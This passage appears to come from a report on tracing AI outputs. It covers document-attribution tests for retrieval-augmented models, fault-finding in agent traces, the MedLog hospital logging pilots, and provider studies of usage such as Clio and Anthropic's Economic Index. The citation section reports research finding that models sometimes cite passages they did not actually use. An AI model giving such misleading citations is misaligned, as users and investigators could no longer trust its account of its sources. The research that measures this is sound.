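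Random removal does better because it sometimes takes out both copies. With all eight combinations of the three documents and no LASSO penalty, the best-fitting formula gives the contract and the first email a weight of 2.2 each and the delivery email a weight of zero. The two copies split the weight of 4.4 that the contract would have without the duplicate. The formula also wrongly predicts that removing only the contract would lower the probability from 0.96 to 0.75, when it actually stays at 0.90. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspected that duplicates would cause this kind of failure. They suggest setting aside some of the runs and checking whether the formula predicts their results.

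Several later methods use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. A document's share is the effect of adding it, averaged over every possible order of adding the documents. In the example, the contract raises the probability by 0.80 if it is added before the first email and by nothing if added after, so each of the two gets 0.40. The shares add up to the full effect, but the equal split is a convention and doesn't show which copy the model used.

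Exact calculation also quickly becomes impractical, because the number of combinations doubles with each document and passes a million at twenty. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) describes exact calculation as feasible only for small numbers of documents, and notes that documents retrieved for the same query tend to overlap. *TokenShapley* (2025) applies the idea to individual tokens, and *MaxShapley* (2025) applies it to search engines that generate answers. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) uses a small, 3-million-parameter neural network to score parts of the input so that software can drop the less useful ones.

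Duplicates are common. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined questions about long documents with charts and tables. In 19.5% of the main test questions, a fact needed for the answer also appeared outside the place the benchmark had marked as its source. In a larger pool of questions, this was true of 14 of the 26 about financial reports. An AI model did the labelling, and two people checked a sample. Their corrections suggest that the overall rate is closer to a third.

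Yuan and colleagues then gave four models six pages that included both the marked passage and a copy, and hid one or both. When they hid only the marked passage, 76–94% of the previously correct answers were still correct. When they also hid every known copy, 20–53% were. So for 41–56% of the answers, a test that removed a single passage would have missed that the answer depended on the fact. They also ran ContextCite on one model. With a copy present, the marked passage scored about a third as much as a passage without copies, and all the copies together scored about as much as one passage without copies. The samples were small, at 25 to 32 answers per model, and the researchers chose inputs that contained a copy. But the result agrees with the arithmetic above, and contract folders are probably at least as repetitive as financial reports.

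The obvious remedy is to remove every copy at once, but that requires finding them all. In three models, Yuan and colleagues' software closed 78% of the gap between hiding one passage and hiding all known copies. When it searched whole documents, though, it found only about half of the pages with copies. Even removing every copy can't show which one the model used. This may not matter for repairs, since the manufacturer would have to correct both the folder and the email, but it could matter for responsibility if different people looked after them.

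### Whether citations identify the source

Even if the assistant had cited the old contract, an investigator might still need these tests, because the citation might not show which document the assistant used. Wallat and colleagues tested how far such citations can be trusted in Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. They gave the model questions from Natural Questions, a set of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia, along with five retrieved passages per question. After the model had answered with citations, they took a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", appended it to another passage and ran the question again. They treated a citation to the altered passage as a sign that the model was matching words rather than using what the passage said.

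When the researchers added the phrase to a random passage, the model cited that passage in 12% of cases (116 of 936). The share was 57% for passages that the model had predicted to be relevant but had not cited, and 55% for passages that it had cited for some other statement. The abstract reports unfaithful behaviour in "up to 57% of the citations", but 57% is the share of one kind of altered passage that the model went on to cite. The share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful could be much lower or higher. The model may also have drawn on the altered passages, since each contained the phrase. The result is therefore good evidence that a model can cite a passage for the wrong reason, but a poor estimate of how often this happens. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) repeats the test with a control that the original lacked.

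Some systems write the whole answer and then search for supporting documents to cite. Wallat and colleagues consider such citations unfaithful by design, since the search can't have influenced a text that already existed. An investigator should therefore ask the application developer when the software adds its citations.

*Cited but Unused* (2026) describes a more direct test. It replaces a value with a false one everywhere in the retrieved passages, including their titles, and generates the answer again. For the letter, the investigator would change "sixty" to "seventy-two" in the contract and the emails. A new draft with seventy-two days would show that the model took the number from the documents, and a draft with sixty would point to its training data. The test discards cases where the answer contains both values or neither. It also excludes questions that already contain the value. If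 the buyer had written "tell them we have sixty days", the test couldn't tell whether "sixty" in the new draft came from her request or from the model's training data.

This test works even when there are duplicates, because it changes every copy at once. An investigator could also give each document a different number and see which number appears in the draft. But the documents would then contradict each other, unlike in June, and that might change how the model treats them.

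*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that inputs and outputs alone can't reveal whether a model used a document, because it can produce identical text from the document or from memory, and that researchers must examine its internal computation. That is convincing for a single run, but comparing runs with different values in the document gives more information, provided that the model handles altered documents as it handled the originals. It might not, for example if a false value is so implausible that the model falls back on its training data. Examining the internals requires the model's weights, which a manufacturer that rents a commercial model doesn't have. In a dispute, changing the values is probably the best test the manufacturer can run.

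### Finding the faulty step in a trace

An agent can have the right documents and still fail because of one bad step, such as a poorly worded search. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested whether a language model can find that step in the log. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 labelled failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together on real-world questions. An algorithm built most of the systems, but people designed one, Magentic-One, which had much longer logs.

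The label for each log is the *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Three experts spent about 84 hours reading and labeling the logs. They were unsure about 15–30% of their labels and discussed those until they agreed. A model scored a point for the step only if it gave the exact step number. These are the results for GPT-4o; the ranges cover tests in which the model was given the correct answer to the original question and tests in which it wasn't.

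| | Algorithm-built systems (up to 10 steps) | Hand-built system (up to 130 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Right agent, reading the whole log at once | 51.1–54.3% | 53.4–55.2% |
| Right agent, guessing at random | 29.1% | 12.0% |
| Right step, reading the whole log at once | 12.5–13.5% | 3.5–5.3% |
| Right step, reading one step at a time | 15.3–25.5% | 7.0–8.8% |
| Right step, guessing at random | 19.1% | 4.2% |

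Naming the agent is easier than finding the step because one agent may act many times. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a prediction can get the step wrong and still name the right agent. Without the correct answer, which an organisation normally won't have, GPT-4o found the step in the short logs less often than random guessing would.

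When any step within five of the right one counted as correct, the best score on the hand-built system's logs rose to 43%, which could at least shorten a person's search. On logs of 93 steps or more, scores for finding the exact step fell to nearly zero. The methods did better when results were combined across all the hand-built system's logs, where each correctly identified the agent that made the largest number of decisive errors. A company could use that to decide which component to improve, even if it couldn't explain a particular failure.

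In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) used traces in an OpenTelemetry format, which is closer to what a company's recording software would produce. They ran a research agent on general questions and a programming agent on software bugs, and gave the programming agent extra restrictions to provoke mistakes. Four people with software experience labelled 841 errors in 148 traces, taking 30 to 40 minutes per trace. A trace could contain several errors, and a model had to report the location and category of each.

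The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 54.6% for location on the research traces and 23.8% on the programming traces. When both location and category had to be right, its scores fell to 18.3% and 5.0%. Length was part of the problem, as the programming traces averaged more than 600,000 tokens and three of the eight models couldn't process them in full.

Some scores reported in 2026 are much higher. *DeFA* (2026) links each step to the earlier steps it draws on and the later ones it affects. In one comparison, it found the exact step in 52.7% of cases with the model GLM-5.2. On the text portion of a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, simply reading one step at a time found the exact step in 66.0–71.7% of cases, depending on the model, and DeFA did better with all three models. But DeFA identified the kind of error in only 34.0–41.0% of cases.

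Both the models and the benchmark have changed since Who&When, so it isn't clear how much of the increase reflects better fault-finding. *ReCast* (2026) reports that Who&When Pro was built by inserting one error into each of a set of successful runs and keeping the 12,326 that then failed. This gives more reliable labels than expert judgement, because the failure demonstrably followed from the inserted error. It may also make the task easier, since an inserted mistake in an otherwise sound run could stand out more than one the agent made itself.

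Other researchers train smaller models to find the faulty step. One of these, AgenTracer, was trained on about 2,500 failures labelled with the faulty step, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026). *StepFinder* (2026) uses a language model only to convert the steps into numbers, then scores each step by how unusual it is. It reports better results on Who&When than methods that ask a language model to find the fault, at a lower cost. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) tries to learn from failed runs without step labels, arguing that such labels are expensive and often ambiguous. This approach would suit organisations best, because they tend to have many failures and hardly any labels.

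### Applying the tests to the castings letter

All the document tests require the full text of the model's input and the original model version. If the manufacturer has both, removal would probably identify the old contract, the email or both. It couldn't identify the new contract, which never reached the model and so can't receive a score. The investigator would learn more by adding the new contract to the stored input and running the request again. If the draft then gave forty-five days, connecting the contract archive would probably have prevented the mistake. If it still gave sixty, the manufacturer would also have to remove the old contract.

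A fault-finding model would have more trouble, because the trace would show a working search and a draft that agreed with the retrieved contract. The actual fault was that nobody had put the new contract where the assistant could read it. If the model had to name a step, as in Who&When, any answer would be misleading. Somebody would also have to tell the model that the task had failed, which nobody knew until August. Running the model on every trace in advance might not help either. All the runs in Who&When had failed, and 144 of the 148 traces in TRAIL contained errors, so neither benchmark shows how often a model would report faults in sound work.

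A manufacturer could measure this using the method behind Who&When Pro. It could take letters that its staff had checked, replace the current contract with an old one in half of the stored inputs and regenerate those drafts. It could then count how many of the inserted faults the tool finds and how many false alarms it raises on the unaltered half. The results would apply only to the kinds of fault inserted.

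## Hospital deployments that logged every model call

Rerunning the request with altered documents can link the sentence about sixty days to the old contract, but it can't link the letter to the halted deliveries. The manufacturer also had no single number that identified its dispute with the supplier across its records. Researchers can more easily study the link between an AI output and later events in hospitals, where each patient has a number that appears in the notes, the laboratory system and the appointment book, and staff record tests, treatments and deaths whether or not anyone used an AI system.

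The largest attempt to use this advantage is MedLog, a protocol for recording each use of an AI model in medicine. *MedLog* (2026), from the Zitnik Lab at Harvard Medical School, announced the results of four pilots in the United States, Switzerland and Vietnam. The designers modelled the protocol on syslog, a common format computers use to send event records to a central server.

### A record built from several messages

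A MedLog record covers one call to a model and has nine fields:

| Field | Content | Link it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Time, protocol version, identifiers | All four |
| Model | Which model ran, in which version | Needed for any rerun |
| User | The person or program that called the model | User |
| Target | The patient or other subject of the output | Outcome |
| Inputs | The data the model received | Content |
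| Artifacts | Intermediate material, such as retrieved text or reasoning steps | Content, workflow |
| Outputs | What the patient or clinician saw | All four |
| Outcomes | What happened later | Outcome |
| Feedback | The user's comments or corrections | Outcome, in part |

The target field is unusual, since few responses in the *Accountability Capture* survey reported recording the people affected by a system's outcomes. In a hospital those people are the patients, and nobody could look up an outcome without the patient's identity.

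Zitnik Lab's *MedLog API Specification*, version 0.0.1, shows how programs build the record from successive messages. The first message is sent when the run begins and lists the model, user, target and inputs. Later messages add an artifact, an output, an outcome or feedback. Each message has its own identifier, and a run identifier and a parent identifier connect it to the others, much as the trace identifier and parent entries connect spans.

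If the model crashes after the first message, the log still contains the input and shows that no output followed. A program that wrote the whole record at the end would lose the failed call. The hospital can also add an outcome months later without changing the earlier messages, which are write-once under the specification.

However, version 0.0.1 requires only the message's own identifier, so a program could send a valid outcome message without a run or parent identifier. Nobody could then link the outcome to a model call unless the outcome's own fields identified the call. A hospital that adopts the protocol should probably require at least one of the two optional identifiers.

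### The Bern alarms

The four deployments differed greatly in size and in what counted as a record:

| Place | Task of the model | Patients | Records | Occasion for a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Predict circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care | 212 | 223,840 | Every prediction, at five-minute intervals |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Predict worsening tetanus | 15 | 3,406 | Every alert |
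| San Diego | Answer questions for a report on sepsis care | 48 | 3,766 | Every call to a language model |
| New York | Predict missed appointments | 791,319 | 2,914,264 | Predictions; the analysis used the last one before each appointment |

The Bern model, BEACON, consists of decision trees that use bedside measurements and laboratory results. On average, each patient contributed about 1,056 records, or 88 hours of monitoring. Records from the same patient resemble each other, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent records would. The MedLog researchers therefore calculated their margins of error by patient. Linking records to users hardly matters here because the model runs on a timer rather than at anyone's request.

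BEACON's alarms were concentrated in the first hour after admission, so the researchers designed a rule that holds back alarms just after a patient is admitted. Finding this pattern required only the workflow link, in this case the position of each alarm in the patient's stay.

Another finding used both the content link and the outcome link. BEACON uses a patient's latest laboratory result for lactate, a substance in the blood that often rises when tissues get too little oxygen. The researchers took the records from the eight hours before a circulatory failure and sorted them by the age of that result. The average predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the results got older, although all these patients were about to deteriorate. BEACON had apparently learned to use a recent test as a sign that doctors were worried. A falling score might therefore reassure a doctor when it reflected only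 old data.

An earlier evaluation found only a minor effect of this kind, but it left out moments with missing lactate or blood-pressure data, which are the moments when laboratory results go stale. Even so, the drop from 0.18 to 0.01 may overstate the effect of age, because doctors decide when to test, and patients with an old result may also have looked healthier in other ways. Researchers could test the effect more directly by changing only the age of the result in the stored inputs and running the model again, much like the document tests for the castings letter.

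The third finding is an outcome link between the model's alarms and doctors' actions. A lactate test followed within four hours of 74% of alarms, compared with 60% of randomly chosen times without an alarm. After adjustment for the time since the previous test, tests came at 1.84 times the usual rate (95% confidence interval 1.29 to 2.62).

The comparison times came from the same patients, within 72 hours of the alarm, so the difference can't be due to sicker patients having more alarms. But it could be because the patients were sicker when the alarms went off. BEACON raises an alarm when a patient's data look worse, and a doctor at the bedside may see the same decline and order a test without noticing the alarm. The MedLog researchers acknowledge this and don't claim that the alarms caused the tests.

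The Bern trial could settle whether alarms prompt testing, because its intensive-care units are randomised to switch between periods with and without BEACON alerts. MedLog covered only patients in the group with alerts. If the model also ran silently for the other group, researchers could compare testing after visible and hidden alarms. If alarms do prompt tests, the finding about old results would also be harder to interpret, because each test would give the model a fresh result, which might raise its next prediction.

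Since each record identified the patient, the researchers could also compare accuracy between groups. They used AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a case where the event happened than to one where it didn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For circulatory failure, AUROC was 0.81 for women and 0.87 for men. The gap between the sexes briefly set off a statistical warning, which the researchers attribute to small numbers of patients in some periods.

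### Tetanus alerts and sepsis reports

At the Hospital for Tropical Diseases in Ho Chi Minh City, a model predicted the course of tetanus from the pulse signal of a wearable sensor. Clinicians left 1,105 annotations in the feedback field of the 3,406 records, stating for example whether an alert reflected real deterioration. The researchers could compare these annotations with the severity grades that ward staff recorded. For one patient, a clinician had dismissed or doubted five alerts that came within six hours of a move to the most severe grade. Alerts also remained frequent during recovery, perhaps because the training data contained few recovering patients.

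The system created a record only when the predicted probability passed 50%, so the log can show false alarms but not deteriorations the model missed. The alerts went to a study clinician who wasn't treating the patient, so an ignored alert doesn't show that anyone neglected the patient, and the pilot can't show whether alerts change treatment. Because it had only 15 patients, the pilot is best understood as a trial of the recording method.

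Only the UC San Diego Health deployment used a language model. US hospitals must report on their care of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and staff normally read the patient's chart to fill in a 63-step form. UC San Diego Health used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, for part of this work, answering 17 kinds of question from the patient's notes. Reports of the three-month pilot mention both 60 and 48 patients because 60 were in the reporting programme during that time, and the system called the language model for 48 of them.

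For each question, the system sampled seven answers and used the majority answer. Because MedLog kept every call, not just the final answer, the researchers could compare all seven. Pairs of answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average. A single different answer among the seven lowers pairwise agreement to 71%, so most sets were unanimous. Agreement was lower on questions that required the model to interpret the notes, such as whether the patient had an infection (86.4%).

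Agreement between answers doesn't measure their accuracy, because seven answers based on a note with the wrong discharge date may all repeat the error. To measure accuracy, the hospital would have to compare the final answers with those of a trained reviewer. The records would make that comparison easy, because each one identifies the patient and the question. Low agreement is still useful for deciding which answers a person should check first.

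### Missed appointments in New York

The Mount Sinai hospitals in New York used a model from Epic, a maker of health-record software, to predict which patients would miss an appointment. Linking each prediction to the patient's attendance was unusually simple because the appointment system already contained both. Over eight months, the model's AUROC was a modest 0.646.

The workflow link, here the appointment's time and department, showed where the predictions failed. The model predicted that 31.7% of patients would miss evening appointments, but 58.5% did. It was therefore poorly *calibrated* for these appointments, meaning its probabilities didn't match the observed rates. Evening appointments made up only 2,122 of the 2.9 million records, so they hardly affected the overall score. Many were for women's health, a service much rarer at other times.

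The researchers also matched appointment dates with the US National Weather Service's archive. In severe weather, missed appointments rose by 5.46 percentage points on average and the AUROC fell by as much as 0.084. They could not have found this explanation by examining only the model and its software.

Some predictions may look wrong in the log because staff acted on them. If staff call a patient because of a high risk score and the call persuades the patient to come, the prediction appears wrong, although the model may have been useful. A hospital needs a record of the call as well as the attendance to recognise such cases, and even then it can't tell whether the patient would have come anyway.

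The New York pilot also leaves it unclear how much MedLog itself contributed. Epic's software already stores each prediction with the appointment, so an analyst could probably have found the evening problem without a new protocol. In Bern, too, the records consisted of pointers to data in the hospital's database. MedLog's main contribution is to organize such data by model call, with the same fields at every site. That should save work when hospitals compare models, but the four pilots didn't compare models across sites. MedLog's designers also ran the tests, and the findings are more about the models' faults than about whether the log was complete. An independent test could make a known number of model calls, including some that fail, and count how many were logged with the correct outcome.

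### Linking an output to an outcome

There are three main ways to fill the outcome field:

- With *attestation*, a person states that an output led to an action. For example, a doctor records that she ordered a test because of an alarm.
- With *closeness in time*, software looks for an event within a set period after the output, such as a lactate test within four hours.
- With *automated queries*, a program searches the hospital's records for a specified outcome, such as a missed appointment, and adds it to the earlier prediction.

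Of these methods, only attestation records why people acted, but it takes staff time, and people may misremember or misreport their reasons. In Ho Chi Minh City, only about a third of the records had annotations, even with a clinician assigned to the task.

The other two methods work for millions of records. When outputs and outcomes are matched by closeness in time, the results depend on the chosen period. If Bern had used 24 hours instead of four, it would have caught more tests that an alarm prompted, but also more that doctors would have ordered anyway. Automated queries only find outcomes recorded in a system the hospital can search. They can miss the outcome if a patient returns to a different hospital or a complication appears a year later. Several AI outputs may also precede the same outcome, as when a patient receives a series of automated messages.

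The MedLog researchers therefore recommend that hospitals grade the strength of each outcome link. The specification doesn't yet make clear that links can differ in strength. It describes the outcome message as a way to "attribute" an outcome to an earlier model run, which suggests that the run contributed to the outcome, and closeness in time alone can't establish that.

### What to keep

The MedLog paper estimates that a hospital could produce between gigabytes and terabytes of records a day. Storing references to data held elsewhere, as in Bern, makes the records smaller and avoids extra copies of confidential information. But if someone corrects a laboratory result in the original database, an investigator who follows the reference may see the corrected value instead of the one the model used, unless the database keeps old versions.

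The researchers also suggest keeping full records during pilots and after model updates, then switching to a sample or to cases that meet a risk rule. They acknowledge that risk rules favour problems people already recognise. A 1% random sample would have kept only about 21 of the New York evening appointments.

The minimum record for clinics with little equipment has three fields: the header, the model and the output. If the network fails, devices can store the record and send it later. It can show how often a clinic uses a model, but it is little help in tracing an individual mistake because it lacks the user, the patient and the input. No version of the log covers a doctor who pastes a patient's history into a chatbot on her own phone.

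### Language models in other hospitals and clinics

Three of MedLog's four models weren't language models, so other studies provide better evidence on AI systems that write text. The largest log comes from Duke University's hospitals, where doctors use a system called Scout to search and summarise a patient's record. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Scout logs each task as one event linked to one user, one patient record, one response and one set of citations. The study analysed 80,465 tasks by 2,635 users over eleven months.

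This gives Duke the user link and the weak form of the content link for each task. Tracing is easier because Scout had no memory between tasks and handled one patient at a time. Scout's own developers carried out the study, and it didn't assess clinical outcomes.

Yeh and colleagues excluded 1,706 of the log's 82,171 records, mostly because they were duplicates or seemed to have data in the wrong fields. A separate export of sessions contained 101 fewer users than the task log, which they attribute to the exports' different dates and purposes. During a security review, Duke also found that it needed a way to verify the audit log independently, so the developers sent prompts and responses to the hospital system's central log store.

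The Duke figures also suggest that storing text need not be a serious obstacle. Scout's models processed about 90 billion tokens. At roughly four bytes per token, these would take up about 360 gigabytes, or a little over one gigabyte a day, even if Duke kept every repeated passage.

*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that a Brussels university hospital ran on its own machines. In one month, 28 physicians had 482 conversations with it. A hospital that runs its own model can keep the exact version for later reruns, which Duke can't ensure for the models it rents.

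Neither log records what a doctor did with the text. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with final notes at UC Irvine's medical center. Two commercial systems had drafted parts of the notes from the audio of consultations. In a sample of 200 notes by 73 clinicians, software found 1,804 insertions, deletions and replacements.

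Most changes concerned medical facts. Tests and procedures appeared in 40.0% of the edited passages, symptoms in 30.3% and medication in 27.3%. In one example, "one pump" of an epilepsy drug was changed to 500 mg. But Guo and colleagues selected only notes with edits, so their figures don't show how often clinicians accept a draft unchanged. An edit also doesn't prove the draft was wrong, since a doctor may add something the patient never said aloud.

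*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) studied 16 clinics in Kenya and compared three texts for each consultation: the clinician's first note, GPT-4o's advice and the final note. Physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations and judged the advice harmful in 115. In 67 of those, the final note fully or partly reflected that advice. Follow-up reviews found no resulting harm to patients. Robert Korom and Bilal Mateen worked on both this study and MedLog, so the two aren't wholly separate.

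This design is stronger than comparing only advice and outcome, because the first note records what the clinician had written before seeing the advice. But Agweyu and colleagues point out that a clinician may already have planned a change and not yet written it down. They also found that many cases with major safety concerns involved advice that endorsed or failed to correct an error in the first note. In such cases the error could reach the final note even if the advice had no effect, so the figure of 67 probably overstates the model's influence.

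Researchers needed a comparison group to learn whether patients fared better or worse. *From model failure to system harm* cites a later trial with 9,691 patients that randomized groups rather than individual patients. The trial found no significant difference in how often treatment had failed after 14 days. Such a trial measures the average effect of offering advice, but it can't identify which of the 67 final notes would have been different without that advice.

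## Studies of use at work from conversation logs and telemetry

Hospital researchers could trace a model's output to a patient's next test or missed appointment. Few other workplaces keep such orderly records, so much of the evidence on AI use at work comes from AI providers, which hold millions of conversations with people in all kinds of jobs. Their staff could not read them all, and many customers would object if they tried, so providers sort the conversations with language models and publish totals. Researchers need records from inside users' organisations to find out what happened to the work afterwards.

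### How Clio sorts conversations

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, built a system called Clio to study how people use them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it turns conversations into totals. Suppose that a thousand buyers ask Claude for help with letters about late payment. Clio would process their conversations like this:

1. A model reads each conversation and extracts *facets*, attributes such as the task or the language. A simple program computes others, such as the number of turns. The model has instructions to omit private information, so the summary of a buyer's task might be "draft a reply to a supplier about a late payment", without the supplier's name.
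2. Clio converts each summary into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the summaries into groups. It assigns each one to the nearest of a chosen number of centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats. There can be many thousands of groups.
3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A single account with a thousand similar conversations therefore can't form a group.
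4. A model reads a sample of the summaries in each remaining group and writes a title and a description, again without private details.
5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.
6. A model arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start from "writing assistance" and work down to narrower tasks.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, so a provider can afford to analyse large samples.

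Step 3 makes the method unsuitable for investigating a single mistake. The castings letter would be one conversation in a group with a title such as "draft business correspondence", and an unusual request would not appear in the results. For safety investigations, however, Anthropic drops the minimum group sizes and the check in step 5, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts. Anthropic used this version to find a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam.

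### Clio's accuracy and privacy tests

Tamkin and colleagues first checked the steps by hand. Reviewers judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. The errors came mainly from long conversations about several topics, where the summary left out some of the requests. The reviewers also checked 5,904 group assignments and found that, on average, 3% of the conversations in a group didn't clearly belong there.

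For a test of the whole system, Claude wrote 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio placed 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set, about harmful subjects, accuracy was 84% across 18 topics. These are good results for broad categories, but the researchers gave Clio the list of topics for the final step, so it didn't have to discover them. Conversations written to fit a topic are also probably tidier than real ones. The test didn't measure finer distinctions, such as between letters about payment terms and letters about delivery dates.

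In the privacy test, a model rated text from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody), and scores of 1 and 2 counted as private. The scale also covers organisations, so a request that names the user's start-up scores 2. By this standard, about 10% of 5,000 raw conversations contained private information. After summarisation, the figure was about 1.5%, and none of the group descriptions scored 3 or below.

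The rater itself had been right on 98% of 1,237 test examples, but researchers and models had made the private ones by subtly editing fictional private details into harmless descriptions. The test therefore measured whether the rater notices private details in a description. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) later examined what a determined attacker could extract, which this test did not cover. Clio also has no formal guarantee such as differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's data can change a published result.

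### Whose work the samples include

The main results in the Clio paper come from one million conversations on Claude's free and Pro plans. Anthropic left out Team and Enterprise customers and all use through its API, which connects other companies' software to the model. The purchasing assistant in the castings case would use an API, so the study would have missed it.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's largest study, used automated classifiers to label messages by topic and purpose. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the sample was 1.5 million conversations, all from consumer plans. Practical guidance, information seeking and writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations, and writing was the most common use at work. To compare occupations, the researchers linked message categories to aggregated employment and education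 categories in a data clean room, a restricted system for joining datasets.

These studies capture some work because people use personal accounts for their jobs, but the exclusions make trends hard to interpret. According to *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% between June 2024 and June 2025. Personal use may have grown faster than work use. But if employers moved their staff to business accounts during that year, work messages would have left the sample, and the personal share would have risen even if nobody's habits had changed.

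Anthropic's later studies include business use. Its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, draws on Claude.ai conversations and API traffic. Anthropic (2026) describes the conversations as consumer use and the API traffic as mostly business use. The API data cover only traffic that goes directly through Anthropic, so they exclude companies' use of Claude through a cloud provider.

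The latest edition, Anthropic's index report of June 2026, also changed the sampling. The previous edition, from March 2026, covered a single week in February. The June edition uses a small sample from every day and can therefore pick up events such as the US tax deadline. On 14 April, groups of conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May, a difference that an annual estimate from the February week alone would have missed.

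| Study | Sample | How it classifies | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues, 2024 | 1 million Claude.ai conversations | Model-written summaries, then groups | Excluded |
| Chatterji and colleagues, 2025 | 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations | Automated labels for topic and purpose | Excluded |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Daily samples of chat, agent products and API traffic | Model-made labels for output, purpose and autonomy | Mostly through the API |

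### What the labels reveal about work

The June index labels each conversation by its main output, which Anthropic calls an *artifact*. The classifier found an artifact in 93% of conversations in the chat product and in Cowork, one of Anthropic's agent products. Among work conversations, 20% produced documents or reports, 9% explanations, 7% email drafts and 6% analyses or summaries.

The type of output is often a poor guide to whether it was for work or personal use. Blog articles and database queries were for work in more than 80% of cases, but 44% of plans were for work and 49% were personal. A classifier therefore needs the rest of the conversation too, and a buyer who writes only "make this firmer" gives it little evidence.

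The index also assigns conversations to occupations by matching their tasks with the jobs that usually involve them. Managers made up 23% of respondents to Anthropic's survey of Claude users, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Anthropic considers the gap consistent with managers using Claude for tasks other than management. So a label like "purchasing task" describes the work, but the person who asked for it may have a different job. To trace an output to its user, an investigator would still need the deployer's staff records.

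Autonomy labels have a similar limit. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of exchange, while the median Claude Code session (Anthropic's coding agent) that produced one had a single human prompt. Anthropic concludes that people delegate more in Claude Code, and the difference was smaller but remained when the same model served both products. But the logs don't record edits made elsewhere, and someone who gives one instruction may still spend an hour revising the result in a word processor.

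### Tool calls without their surroundings

The problem is greater for agents that other companies build. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines 998,481 tool calls from the company's API, each a single action such as searching a folder or sending a message. Claude read the available context for each call and rated risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible.

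Anthropic analysed single calls because it has no reliable way to group a customer's requests into sessions. Even if an application has its own trace identifier, the provider may not receive or use it. Sampling single calls also gives more weight to agents that take many steps, so an agent that edits forty files can appear forty times as often as one that sends a single letter.

Anthropic also can't see what the calls led to. It couldn't tell whether financial trades that Claude ordered had taken place, and it believes that many apparent data thefts were security tests. It treats its figures for human involvement as an upper bound, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. But it acknowledges that a customer may have people review an agent's work later, outside the API. The true share could be higher or lower than the estimate.

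The 0.8% figure for irreversible actions is even harder to apply to the castings letter. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, but the purchasing assistant only saved a draft, and the buyer sent the letter outside the application. The provider's data would contain a harmless call to save a draft, although the letter could not be taken back.

Because Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, Anthropic can connect the requests in a session. New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users watching for problems instead of approving every step. That seems plausible, but the log records only the interruptions, so a user who watched carefully and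 saw nothing wrong looks the same in it as one who wasn't watching.

### A draft that nobody may have used

A provider can correctly classify a conversation as "drafting a contract" without knowing whether the user sent the draft, gave it to a lawyer who rewrote it, or closed the window. It usually can't tell who signed the contract or whether a dispute followed. Tamkin and colleagues list this as a fundamental limitation of Clio, which analyses conversations but not the actions that follow them. Better classifiers wouldn't remove this limitation, because the missing facts aren't in the transcript.

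In Anthropic's index report of January 2026, Claude also estimates from the transcript how successful each conversation was. The castings conversation would probably have scored well, because the buyer received a clear reply and didn't complain at the time. This estimate can detect a user's frustration or an unfinished task, but can't reliably detect an error that the user also missed.

The provider can ask users about effects, as Anthropic has begun to do. For the June index, it linked the survey answers of about 9,700 people to up to 20 of each person's sessions. Of these respondents, 86% reported gains in speed and 69% reported gains in quality. The link lets researchers compare people who use Claude in different ways, such as those who delegate whole tasks and those who work step by step, but it doesn't connect a reported gain to a particular output. The sample excluded infrequent users,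 and only 12% of respondents were women.

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. They described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and a conversation log is unlikely to show that a company decided not to fill a vacancy. They also said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around AI.

Frequency can also be a poor measure of importance. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis made up 33.7% of scientists' Claude sessions in a set of 207,049 sessions. But scientists in a survey ranked developing ideas and gathering data as more important to research results.

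### Joining AI use to work records

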